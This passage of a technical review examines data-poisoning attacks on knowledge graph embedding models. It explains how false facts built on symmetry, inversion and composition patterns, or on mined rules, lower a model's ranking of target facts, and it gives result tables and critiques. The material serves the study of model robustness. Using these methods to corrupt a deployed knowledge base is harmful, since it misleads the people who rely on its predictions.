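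Bhardwaj also writes that the attack doesn't apply to models such as RotatE, whose scoring functions don't fit the division into additive and multiplicative models, although the equations for multiplicative models suit RotatE better than they suit DistMult.

### Choosing the decoy

The attacker could pick almost any entity as the decoy. Bhardwaj and colleagues try three ways of choosing one, all of which use the clean model's scores or vectors. *When Confidence Turns Against You*, by Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, therefore classes the attack as white-box, meaning the attacker can see inside the model.

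The simplest choice is the false answer that the clean model ranks just below the target. Its score is probably close to the target's, so a small increase may be enough to rank it above the target.

Another choice of decoy is the entity at the greatest cosine distance from the correct answer, whose vector points most nearly the opposite way. This method would never pick Bob in the worked example, because Bob and Joe point in almost the same direction. Suppose instead that Bob is (−2, −1), exactly opposite Joe. A step of size 1, a fifth of the earlier one, then moves Karl to about (−0.85, −0.42). The target's score falls from 2.5 to −2.1, and the decoy's rises from −2.5 to 1.1. A dissimilar decoy can thus work by pulling Karl away from Joe. With a similar decoy, both scores rise, so the decoy's has to rise enough to overtake the target's.

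The most elaborate choice uses a soft truth score, which measures how well the model's scores agree with a rule for particular entities. The logistic function σ first turns the score of each fact into a truth value φ between 0 and 1. The truth value of "a and b" is φ(a) × φ(b), and that of "not a" is 1 − φ(a). Since "a implies b" means "not a, or b", the soft truth score of a rule works out as

φ(body ⇒ head) = 1 − φ(body) × (1 − φ(head)).

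For composition, φ(body) is the product of the truth values of the two body facts.

Suppose a ComplEx model gives (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) a score of 2 and (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) a score of −1. Their truth values are 0.88 and 0.27, so the soft truth score of the symmetry rule is 1 − 0.88 × 0.73, or 0.36. If both facts scored −1, the soft truth score would be 0.80. It is low only when the rule's body has a high truth value and its head has a low one.

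The attacker picks the decoy with the lowest soft truth score. Bhardwaj and colleagues reason that if the model relies on the rule to predict the target, a decoy that breaks the rule has room to rise once the rule's body is added to the graph. One could object that the model already scores this body as plausible and the head as implausible, so adding the body may change little.

For DistMult and symmetry, the soft truth score doesn't indicate whether the rule is broken. The rule's body and head always have the same truth value p, so the soft truth score is 1 − p(1 − p). Its minimum is 0.75, at p = 0.5, where DistMult gives the fact a score of zero. The method therefore selects the entity for which DistMult's prediction is least certain, which has nothing to do with symmetry.

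### Choosing the linking entity

A composition attack also needs an entity to connect Karl to the decoy, as Account17 did above. WN18RR has about 1.6 billion possible pairs of a decoy and a linking entity. When choosing by soft truth score, Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore group linking entities with similar vectors into clusters, using 300 clusters for DistMult on WN18RR. For each cluster, they find the decoy with the lowest score, then keep the decoy with the lowest score overall. The other two methods choose the decoy without considering the link.

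Once the decoy is chosen, the attack selects the linking entity that gives the highest soft truth score, on the grounds that the decoy then satisfies the rule. But the head's truth value is now fixed, so the score is highest when the body is least plausible. Suppose the decoy's truth value is 0.27. If a linking entity gives the two body facts truth values of 0.9 each, the score is 0.41. If another gives them values of 0.1 each, the score is 0.99. The attack selects the second entity because logic counts any rule with a false body as true.

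This may explain why St. John's University was treated as a film. It also means the composition results could understate what a better composition attack would achieve. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude from their experiments that this step could be improved.

### The cost of each attack

Using a relation pattern greatly narrows the search for false facts. For DistMult on FB15k-237, the search covers 3,342 targets, 237 relations and 14,505 entities. Trying every relation and entity on one side of each target would take about 11.5 billion evaluations. A symmetry attack fixes the relation in advance and only has to compare entities, which takes about 48 million evaluations.

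In the table, t is the number of targets, R the number of relations, E the number of entities and k the number of clusters. The times come from Bhardwaj's thesis and cover choosing the additions for all of DistMult's targets, but not training or clustering.

| Attack | Facts per target | Growth of the search | Seconds, WN18RR | Seconds, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 2 | tE | 3 | 10 |
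| Inversion | 2 | R² + tE | 6 | 10 |
| Composition, decoy by rank or cosine | 4 | R² + tE | 8–9 | 22–23 |
| Composition, decoy by soft truth | 4 | R² + ktE | 988 | 916 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 | a sample of tRE | 19 | 258 |
| Gradient similarity | 2 | facts near the targets | 40–52 | 1,811–2,131 |

Choosing a decoy by rank adds a factor of log E for sorting, which makes little difference in practice. The number of false facts may matter more to an attacker than the computing time. With 1,315 targets, a composition attack on DistMult can add as many as 5,260 false facts to WN18RR, which is 6% of its training set and twice the maximum for a symmetry attack. The actual numbers are slightly lower because Bhardwaj and colleagues remove duplicates and facts that the graph already contains.

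### Results on the two benchmarks

Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked the test facts that each clean model ranked in its top ten. Each cell gives the MRR and then the Hits@1 of these targets.

| Attack | DistMult, WN18RR | ComplEx, WN18RR | ConvE, WN18RR | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ComplEx, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.45 |
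| Symmetry, soft truth | 0.66 / 0.40 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.56 / 0.41 | 0.51 / 0.34 |
| Symmetry, rank | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.53 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.38 |
| Symmetry, cosine | 0.57 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.43 | 0.67 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.31 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.52 / 0.37 |
| Inversion, soft truth | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.56 / 0.41 |
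| Inversion, rank | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.40 |
| Inversion, cosine | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.39 | 0.56 / 0.42 |
| Composition, soft truth | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.57 / 0.43 |
| Composition, rank | 0.85 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.56 / 0.41 |
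| Composition, cosine | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.42 | 0.56 / 0.42 |

On WN18RR, the best symmetry attacks cut the MRR from 0.90 to 0.57 (36%) for DistMult, from 0.89 to 0.56 (37%) for ComplEx and from 0.92 to 0.61 (34%) for ConvE. The original paper gives the ComplEx reduction as 33%, which the thesis corrects. Random facts near the targets reduced MRR by at most 6%. The share of queries for which ComplEx ranked the correct answer first fell from 84% to 24%.

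Inversion and composition attacks did far less damage than symmetry attacks, and it isn't clear that using the patterns helped. The older attack by Zhang and colleagues, which uses no patterns, lowered the MRR further than either of them for DistMult (to 0.82) and ComplEx (to 0.76). Bhardwaj also tested false facts made by altering the two training facts with the most influence on each target. When influence was measured by gradient similarity, these false facts lowered ComplEx's MRR to 0.75, also further than inversion or composition.

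All the models in this study use binary cross-entropy, the loss that CRIAGE assumes, so the choice of loss can't explain why CRIAGE's additions did no better here than random ones.

Composition attacks look slightly stronger than inversion attacks when measured by Hits@1. For ComplEx, the best composition attack lowered Hits@1 to 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the best inversion attack, but the composition attack used twice as many false facts.

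The symmetry attack probably succeeds on WN18RR partly because the training set contains the swapped versions of many test facts. *LineaRE* (2020), which introduces another embedding model, reports that this is true of 34.65% of test facts, or about 1,086. If DistMult ranks most of these easy facts in its top ten, they make up most of its 1,315 targets. For such a target, the swapped fact (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) is already in the graph, and adding (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) gives the decoy the same kind of support. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report results for these targets separately, so we can't tell how well the attack works on the others.

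In FB15k-237, no test fact has its swapped version in the training set, and the attacks did much less damage there. MRR fell from 0.61 to 0.46 for DistMult and from 0.61 to 0.51 for ComplEx and ConvE. Random facts near the targets lowered it to 0.54, 0.54 and 0.56 respectively, so the choice of facts accounts for only 0.08, 0.03 and 0.05 of the drop. For ComplEx on this graph, the attack of Zhang and colleagues does equally well, lowering MRR to 0.51 and Hits@1 to 0.38, although Bhardwaj and colleagues write that their own attacks outperform earlier ones in every case.

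Inversion and composition attacks on FB15k-237 were about as effective as random edits. The inversion result is easy to explain, because neither benchmark has many inverse relations left. *Bringing Light Into the Dark* (2020), a large comparison of embedding models, detected none in either graph when it required a rule to hold 97% of the time. Jin and colleagues found a few in FB15k-237 with a lower threshold, so the attack's search might occasionally have found a real one. On WN18, which still has its inverse relations, inversion was the strongest attack against ComplEx.

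The composition attack fails on FB15k-237 even though composition is common there. *LineaRE* reports that a path of two or three facts can be used to infer 90.4% of FB15k-237's test facts, compared with 8.3% of WN18RR's. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that models prefer short, simple patterns, which would make them harder to deceive through composition. The failure could equally be due to the implausible linking entities, or to the abundance of genuine paths, since one more path to the decoy adds little to what the model already has.

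### Which decoys worked best

No way of choosing decoys was best in every symmetry attack. Cosine distance lowered MRR the most for DistMult on both graphs and for ComplEx on FB15k-237. Soft truth worked best against ConvE on both graphs and tied with rank against ComplEx on WN18RR. It was also the least reliable, because against ComplEx on FB15k-237 it left the MRR at 0.56, no lower than random edits did. Rank, which takes the next-ranked answer, was never the sole best method, but it always did more damage than random edits.

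The methods also differ in how far the correct answers fall. From the MRR and Hits@1 we can calculate the average reciprocal rank of the correct answers that did not come first:

(MRR − Hits@1) / (1 − Hits@1).

On WN18RR, the correct answers' mean reciprocal rank is between 0.42 and 0.46 when the attacker chooses decoys by soft truth or rank. Second place would give 0.5, so in many of these cases probably only the decoy overtook the correct answer. With cosine distance, the mean is lower, between 0.33 and 0.41, as we would expect if a dissimilar decoy shifts the subject's vector enough that other candidates also outrank the correct answer.

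The largest single falls in Bhardwaj's list are consistent with this. For symmetry attacks on ComplEx in WN18RR, which has 40,559 entities, the biggest drop was about 13,400 places with soft truth, 34,900 with rank and 40,554 with cosine distance. In the last case, the target fact was that "scratch" and "scabies" are derivationally related, and the attack added two facts, one linking "itch" to "scratch" and the other "scabies" to "itching". A decoy can itself lower the target by only one place in each query, so nearly every entity in the graph must have overtaken the correct answer. False alternatives may have contributed, because training on the first added fact treats "scabies" as a wrong substitute for "itch", unless the graph already links "scabies" to "scratch".

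## Does capturing a pattern make a model exposed through it?

On WN18RR, symmetry attacks did far more damage than inversion or composition attacks. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat this as evidence of which patterns the models rely on. They reason that if a model is sensitive to a pattern, an attack built on that pattern should work, so attacks could also be used to test what a model has learned.

The inference rests on four assumptions:

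1. When a model has learned a pattern, adding the body of the rule to its training graph raises the score of the head.
2. The attack adds the right body.
3. Raising the decoy lowers the target.
4. Nothing else about the added facts lowers the target.

A failed attack is evidence that the model doesn't rely on the pattern, but only if the attack added the right facts and raising the decoy's score would have lowered the target's rank. A successful attack is evidence that the model does rely on it, but only if the same facts wouldn't have done the same damage for another reason.

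### Inversion when the graph contains inverse relations

If learning a pattern exposes a model to attacks through it, inversion attacks should work better on WN18, which keeps the inverse relations that WN18RR lacks. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this by running all their attacks on WN18. Each cell gives the targets' MRR, then their Hits@1.

| Attack on WN18 | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE |
|---|---|---|---|
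| None | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| Random facts near target | 0.80 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.61 |
| Symmetry, soft truth | 0.62 / 0.30 | 0.90 / 0.82 | 0.58 / 0.27 |
| Symmetry, rank | 0.59 / 0.27 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.62 / 0.33 |
| Symmetry, cosine | 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.35 |
| Inversion, soft truth | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.61 |
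| Inversion, rank | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.68 | 0.79 / 0.61 |
| Inversion, cosine | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.87 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.63 |
| Composition, soft truth | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.77 / 0.62 |
| Composition, rank | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.58 |
| Composition, cosine | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.77 / 0.62 |

ComplEx behaves as the argument predicts on WN18, where the best inversion attack lowers its MRR from 0.99 to 0.84 and the best symmetry attack lowers it only to 0.89. On WN18RR, the symmetry attack is stronger, lowering MRR to 0.56, compared with 0.80 for inversion. Random facts near the target barely affect ComplEx on WN18, so noise can't explain the result there.

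The ranks after the best inversion attack are also consistent with this. Correct answers that no longer rank first have an average reciprocal rank of about 0.50, as they would if each had dropped to second place, behind only the decoy.

Some of the shift from symmetry to inversion may come from a difference in targets between the two graphs. On WN18RR, the facts that ComplEx ranks in its top ten are largely symmetric. On WN18, it can also rank the hierarchical facts that highly, because their inverses are in the training set.

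Against DistMult and ConvE, inversion attacks did no more damage than random edits, even on WN18, and symmetry attacks remained by far the strongest. For DistMult, this is true almost by definition, because the only vector that makes a relation the inverse of r is r itself. The symmetry attack is therefore already the ideal inversion attack.

ConvE's results are harder to explain, because nothing in its scoring function forces symmetry, but its training procedure may. Bhardwaj's thesis explains that each model learns to predict the object from the subject and relation, and the subject from the object and relation, using the same relation vector in both directions. If ConvE also passes the object through the same filters when predicting the subject, every training fact teaches it the swapped fact too. That would explain why ConvE's results look so much like DistMult's, and why its clean Hits@1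 on WN18 is only 0.63, even though the targets were chosen because it ranked them in the top ten. By comparison, the ConvE of Dettmers and colleagues reached an MRR of 0.943 over the entire test set. The results may therefore reflect this implementation rather than ConvE in general.

### Whether the attack adds the right relation

Bhardwaj and colleagues search for inverse relations by looking for a product of vectors close to 1, which isn't the right condition for DistMult or ComplEx. The search can even rank an unrelated relation above the true inverse.

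Suppose the vector for owns in ComplEx is 2 + i. Its true inverse is 2 − i, and their product is 5, which is 4 away from the desired value of 1. An unrelated relation with a vector close to zero gives a product close to 0, which is only about 1 away, so the search picks that relation instead. In this one-entry example, the search picks a very short vector over the true inverse whenever the squared length of the relation's vector exceeds 2. The same problem occurs in DistMult, where the criterion selects for the right signs but the wrong sizes. So the search can succeed only if the relation vectors have suitable lengths.

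The formula as printed, |r′rᵀ − 1|, has another problem. If the vectors are rows, it compares their dot product with 1. But the derivation requires each pair of corresponding entries to multiply to 1, and with 200 entries that would give a dot product of 200.

The search often selected strange relations. For ComplEx on WN18RR, Bhardwaj lists the three inversion attacks with the largest effect on a single target, one for each way of choosing decoys. All three use "derivationally related form" as the inverse of hypernym. That relation is symmetric and links words built from the same root, such as a verb and its noun, regardless of whether one is more general than the other.

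On FB15k-237, the search treated the relation between a TV programme and its language as the inverse of the relation between a topic and its type of web page. To attack a fact about Coldplay's official website, it added that "lead vocalist" is a TV programme in the language Coldplay. It also paired the relation from an ethnicity to its members with one about places in US housing data. Bhardwaj suggests that these two relations connect roughly the same types of entity in reverse order, but elsewhere in the thesis the housing relation links the city of Pompano Beach to itself.

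The search had no correct answer to find on WN18RR, so the weak inversion results on that dataset don't show whether the models would follow an inversion they had learned.

WN18 has known inverse pairs, such as hypernym and hyponym, but the thesis gives no examples of the relations the search chose. DistMult's results suggest that it often chose badly. Inversion attacks on DistMult left the MRR at 0.79 or above, while reusing the target's relation, which is the correct choice for this model, lowered it to 0.50. Using the known pairs on WN18 instead of searching would be a simple fix.

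### When decoys and targets rise together

The attack uses the correct equations for TransE's inverse and composed relations, so TransE avoids this selection problem and should be the fairest test of the argument. However, its results fit the argument worst. The cells again give MRR and Hits@1.

| Attack on TransE | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | WN18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 / 0.03 | 0.63 / 0.48 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
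| Random facts near target | 0.28 / 0.01 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.18 |
| Random facts anywhere, 2 per target | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.57 / 0.33 |
| Random facts anywhere, 4 per target | 0.34 / 0.02 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.22 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.57 / 0.42 | 0.43 / 0.16 |
| Symmetry, soft truth | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.60 |
| Symmetry, rank | 0.25 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 0.34 |
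| Symmetry, cosine | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 0.41 / 0.13 |
| Inversion, soft truth | 0.34 / 0.03 | 0.62 / 0.46 | 0.59 / 0.34 |
| Inversion, rank | 0.25 / 0.02 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.55 / 0.34 |
| Inversion, cosine | 0.25 / 0.01 | 0.59 / 0.44 | 0.51 / 0.25 |
| Composition, soft truth | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.51 | 0.53 / 0.25 |
| Composition, rank | 0.57 / 0.32 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.67 / 0.47 |
| Composition, cosine | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.63 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.32 |

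Composition attacks on WN18RR improved TransE's predictions for the targets, raising their MRR from 0.36 to at least 0.53 and the share ranked first from 3% to about 30%. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the decoys' ranks had also improved, on both WN18RR and FB15k-237, so the added facts did what the pattern predicts even though the attack failed.

A target and a decoy can both rise in rank by overtaking other candidates. If Joe, the target, moves from third place to first and Bob, the decoy, moves from tenth to second, both reciprocal ranks rise. The attack succeeds only if Bob overtakes Joe, and an improvement in Bob's rank doesn't show that he has.

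Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that TransE is so sensitive to composition that adding the pattern to a graph without it improves every prediction. They point out that the gain is larger on WN18RR, which has almost no compositions, than on FB15k-237, which has many. But they report results only for targets and decoys, and they would need results for the full test set to support the claim about every prediction.

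The jump in first places suggests another explanation. Thousands of new facts may push some relation vectors away from zero, so that TransE no longer ranks the subject as the best answer to its own query. Counting how often the subject ranks first before and after the attack would show whether this happened.

The symmetry attack with soft truth decoys also raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR to 0.57. A possible reason follows from the published formulas. TransE's scores are never positive, so no fact has a truth value above 0.5. If the relation vector is also zero, the soft truth score is lowest for the entity closest to the subject, which is the subject itself. The attack would choose Karl as his own decoy and add (Karl, affiliated_with, Karl). Filtered ranking would then remove Karl from the candidates as a known answer, and Joe would move up a place.

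This explanation is a conjecture. It fails if the attack code excludes links from an entity to itself or adds TransE's training margin to the score before computing truth values.

TransE on WN18 is the most direct counterexample. The model can represent inversion exactly, the graph contains inverse relations, and the attack uses the right equation to find them. Yet the inversion attacks left the MRR between 0.51 and 0.59, while random facts near the targets lowered it to 0.46.

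Geometry may explain this, because an edit that agrees with the pattern can require less change to the model's vectors than one that doesn't. In the earlier example, Karl is at (1, 2), affiliated_with is (2, −1) and Joe is at (3, 2). If has_affiliate is the exact inverse, (−2, 1), then the added triple (Bob, has_affiliate, Karl) fits exactly when Bob is at (3, 1), near Joe. If Bob is a close competitor, he is already near that point, and training has little to change. A random fact about Karl is more likely to conflict with his current position and move his vector away from it.

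### Damage that doesn't depend on the pattern

Symmetry attacks with cosine decoys lowered TransE's MRR on WN18RR from 0.36 to 0.24, although TransE can represent a symmetric relation only by giving it a zero vector. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that the added fact (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) makes the model learn Karl's vector as a step from Bob's, which moves that vector and so changes the score of (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe).

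With Bob at (0, 5), fitting the added fact exactly would move Karl to (2, 4). Karl + affiliated_with then becomes (4, 3), and Joe's distance from it grows from 1 to about 1.4. Bob's distance shrinks only from 5 to about 4.5, so Bob, the decoy, still ranks far behind Joe. In general, if TransE fits the added fact exactly, the decoy's distance is twice the length of the relation vector. Unless that vector is short, bystanders can overtake the target, but the decoy is unlikely to.

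This explanation is plausible, but it applies to any added fact that moves Karl, so it weakens the claim that TransE is sensitive to symmetry. The attack of Zhang and colleagues, which ignores patterns, also lowered the MRR to 0.24. Random facts near the target did two thirds of that damage, lowering the MRR to 0.28. On the other two graphs, the best symmetry attack beat the attack of Zhang and colleagues by 0.04 and 0.02.

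For the other models, the published results contain a better control than random edits. When the attacker chooses decoys by rank or cosine distance, the choice doesn't depend on the pattern. The symmetry and inversion attacks then connect the same target entities to the same decoys in the same direction. The two attacks differ only in the relation they use. The table compares the two attacks' MRRs for decoys chosen by rank.

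| Model | WN18RR, target's relation | WN18RR, supposed inverse | WN18, target's relation | WN18, supposed inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| ComplEx | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| ConvE | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| TransE | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

On WN18RR, where the supposed inverse relation is always wrong, using it to link the decoy to the target damages DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE about as much as adding a random fact near the target. Reversing the target's own relation does far more damage. The relation in the added fact therefore matters, so most of the damage to these three models can't come from displaced vectors or from a new link to the decoy. Results are similar when decoys are chosen by cosine distance.

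The inversion attacks also use decoys but achieve little on WN18RR, so the comparison also answers an objection in Bhardwaj's thesis. The objection is that the decoys, rather than the patterns, might explain why attacks with decoys succeed, since these attacks aim directly at the target's rank, while attacks on influential facts aim at its score.

On WN18RR, changing the relation has no effect for TransE. This may be because TransE is insensitive to the relation, or because many relation vectors are so close to zero that the search for an inverse returns another near-zero vector, which would make the two attacks nearly identical.

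Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the success of symmetry attacks on DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE to the models' symmetric scoring functions. This is right for DistMult. But ComplEx scores the two directions of a relation differently unless training makes the relation's vector real, so its vulnerability on WN18RR must come largely from what it learned from that dataset. Symmetry attacks harm ComplEx much less on WN18, which supports this explanation.

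Even for DistMult, some of the damage may not come through the decoy. Training on the added fact can also teach the model to reject the reversed target, which, because of symmetry, would cause damage even if the decoy never rose.

### Evidence from synthetic graphs

A composition attack is similarly ambiguous. It adds a path from Karl through Account17 to Bob, which completes the body of a rule but also puts Bob two steps away from Karl. A model that ranks nearby entities higher would rank Bob higher even if it had captured no rule.

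Douglas, Simkin and colleagues (2021), in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They distinguish learning rules between relations from "network learning", which uses the connections but ignores their labels, and from learning simple statistics, such as which entities often follow a given relation.

In one experiment, they generated graphs with 10,000 entities and 2,499 separate triangles. Each triangle is an instance of the same composition, with relation 1 from A to B, relation 2 from B to C, and relation 3 from A to C. They trained TransE on 80% of these facts, plus varying numbers of random facts as noise. They also trained a version that kept the relation vectors at their random starting values and changed only the entity vectors.

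| Random facts per triangle fact | TransE, MRR | TransE, rule error | Frozen relations, MRR | Frozen relations, rule error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1.78 |

The rule error is the length of **r₁** + **r₂** − **r₃** divided by the average length of a relation vector, so an error of 0 means TransE has learned the composition perfectly. The best possible MRR is about 0.64, because a hidden fact is predictable only if the other two sides of its triangle are still in the training set, which happens with probability 0.8².

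Ordinary TransE learned the rule almost exactly in the clean graph. This supports the assumption that a model able to represent a composition will learn it from enough examples. But the frozen version, whose relation vectors don't satisfy the rule, predicted nearly as well. Correct predictions of composed facts and successful composition attacks are therefore both poor evidence that a model uses the composition. A suitable control for such an attack would add the same path with unrelated relations.

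With three random facts for each fact in a triangle, the frozen version did much worse than ordinary TransE. The relation vectors evidently matter more when closeness is less reliable. Douglas and colleagues describe the rule as well learned even here, but an error of 0.73 is large, given that three unrelated vectors of equal length would have an error of about 1.7.

They also replaced every relation label in real graphs with a single label and retrained the models. To make the test harder, they ranked each correct answer against 500 candidates, half of them drawn from entities that often occur with the relation. On WN18, the MRR of both ComplEx and DistMult fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. On FB15k, ComplEx's MRR fell from 0.82 to 0.12.

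A model can therefore do well on WN18 by learning that a link in one direction usually comes with a link in the other, without learning which relations are inverses. This makes ComplEx's accuracy on WN18 weaker evidence that it uses inversion. The attack results are better evidence. With the same decoys, attacks using the supposed inverse lowered ComplEx's MRR by 0.05 more, and its Hits@1 by 11 percentage points more, than attacks using the target's own relation.

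### The missing test on RotatE

RotatE would be a good model for testing the argument, because researchers can read the patterns from its vectors. Sun and colleagues plotted the rotation angles that RotatE learned on WN18. For the relation "similar to", every angle was close to zero or a half turn, as symmetry requires. The angles for the relation "hypernym" showed no such pattern. The angles of two inverse relations added up to zero or a full turn.

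Bhardwaj's reason for excluding RotatE concerns only the search for relations. A symmetry attack needs no such search and could run on RotatE unchanged.

If RotatE fits the added fact exactly, so that **bob** ∘ **r** = **karl**, then the decoy's error is the length of **bob** ∘ **r** ∘ **r** − **bob**. This is zero when every angle is zero or a half turn, and largest when every angle is a quarter turn. If the argument is right, symmetry edits in that experiment should therefore raise decoys for "similar to" but not for hypernym. If targets of both kinds fell equally far, displacement would be the better explanation.

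Douglas and colleagues included RotatE when they added random facts to real graphs. On FB15k-237, RotatE's MRR on the harder ranking fell from 0.39 to 0.23 when they added as many random facts as there were training facts, while that of PairRE, a related model, fell only from 0.38 to 0.34. This experiment measures tolerance of noise and does not test particular patterns. The clean runs may also be unreliable. On WN18, RotatE's MRR rose from 0.66 to 0.94 when they added 20% random facts, probably because the clean model was badly tuned.

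### From models to single predictions

Bhardwaj and colleagues write that the relative success of the attacks shows a model's reliance on a pattern in theory, but that such claims are hard to make in practice because nobody has properly defined the patterns in the benchmarks. Counts of the patterns, such as those by Jin and colleagues, only partly solve this problem because they describe the graph, and a model may have learned more or less than the graph contains.

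The argument is strongest for ComplEx. The model's greatest weakness changed from symmetry to inversion when the training graph included inverse relations, and the choice of relation made a difference on both graphs. DistMult's exposure to symmetry is equally clear, though its scoring function already implied it. ConvE's results may reflect how it was trained. For TransE, pattern-based attacks rarely did much more damage than other attacks, and several did less. The failed inversion and composition attacks on the other models are weak evidence for or against the argument, because many of the added facts didn't fit the pattern.

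None of this identifies which of a model's predictions an attacker can change. The symmetry attacks with the largest effect on ComplEx in WN18RR include two on hypernym facts, although hypernym isn't symmetric. Bhardwaj suggests that the graph structure around these facts made them sensitive anyway. One of these attacks targeted the fact that a Roman deity is a kind of immortal. It added that a Greco-Roman deity is a kind of Roman deity and that an immortal is a kind of mythology, and the target fell by about 34,900 places in the model's ranking.

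The inversion attack used the same four entities but replaced hypernym with "derivationally related form", which is not its inverse, and the same target fell by about 40,300 places. On average, using the wrong relation made an attack on ComplEx in WN18RR much weaker, but for this prediction it did slightly more damage. Each figure comes from a single retraining, so the difference between them may be chance, but both falls are very large.

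ComplEx on WN18 shows the opposite problem. Inversion supported nearly all of its targets, since the training set contains the inverses of about 94% of the test facts. Yet the best inversion attack displaced the correct answer from first place in only about 31% of the queries and left it there in 68%. The attack typically gives the decoy one inverse fact, which is the same kind of support the correct answer already has. Something other than the pattern must then determine which ranks first, such as the other facts about both entities or how far ahead the correct answer was before the attack.

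## Rules mined from the graph as predictors of the facts that matter

An attacker who knows nothing about a model can still use regularities in its training graph to guess which facts a prediction depends on, whatever the model's scoring function. If deleting those facts does as much damage as deleting facts chosen with full access to the model, the graph alone is a good guide to which edits matter.

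### Support and confidence

A rule miner is a program that searches a graph for if-then rules and counts how often each one is right. A rule makes one prediction for each pair of entities x and y that satisfies its body. Its support is the number of these predictions that are already facts in the graph, and its confidence is the support divided by the number of predictions. For the bank's original four facts, three simple rules have these values:

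| Rule | Predictions | Support | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x, owns, y) ⇒ (y, is_owned_by, x) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (x, is_owned_by, y) ⇒ (y, owns, x) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (x, affiliated_with, y) ⇒ (y, affiliated_with, x) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top rule predicts (Account42, is_owned_by, Karl), which is in the graph, and (Account17, is_owned_by, Bob), which is true but missing. The missing fact counts as an error under this measure, so an incomplete graph makes good rules look worse than they are. Jin and colleagues' version of confidence excludes predictions for which the graph has no answer, so this rule would have a confidence of 1.

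The middle rule has perfect confidence, but only one example supports it. A rule that is right 120 times out of 200 has lower confidence but much better evidence.

Rules can also mention particular entities. *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2023) points out that existing rule-based explanations of embedding models capture only general patterns. They can't express, for example, that people with US nationality tend to speak English, although a model may well have learned this.

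### From a prediction back to a fact

Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, use mined rules to attack embedding models. Their method is abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to facts that would explain it. Here the observation is the model's prediction, and the explanation is a set of training facts from which a rule derives that prediction.

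Their rule miner, AnyBURL, looks for three kinds of rule:

- One relation implies another between the same two entities, in the same or the opposite direction. This covers symmetry, inversion and hierarchy.
- Two relations in a chain imply a third, as in composition.
- A link to one named entity implies a link to another. For example, whatever nutrient milk contains, cheese contains too (confidence 0.86).

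They leave out longer chains because earlier work suggested that embedding models represent them poorly. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Run AnyBURL on the training graph for 100 seconds.
2. For a target such as (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe), find every rule that predicts it from facts in the graph.
3. Take the rule with the highest confidence. The one or two facts in its grounded body are the explanation. If a chain rule has several groundings, pick one at random.
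4. For a deletion, remove the fact in the explanation, or a random one if there are two.
5. For an addition, copy that fact but replace one entity with a random one that never appears in that position with that relation. The new fact must still contain one of the target's entities.

Suppose 200 pairs of people in the bank's full graph share an account, and 120 of these pairs are affiliated. The shared-account rule then has a confidence of 0.6. If Karl and Joe share Account42 and no better rule predicts their affiliation, the attack deletes either (Karl, owns, Account42) or (Account42, is_owned_by, Joe). If the attack adds a fact instead, it might add (Karl, owns, Dublin), provided nobody in the graph owns Dublin.

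After the 100 seconds of rule mining, choosing an edit takes about 0.05 seconds. The attacker does not need the model's vectors, scoring function or loss, although the experiment used the clean model to select targets.

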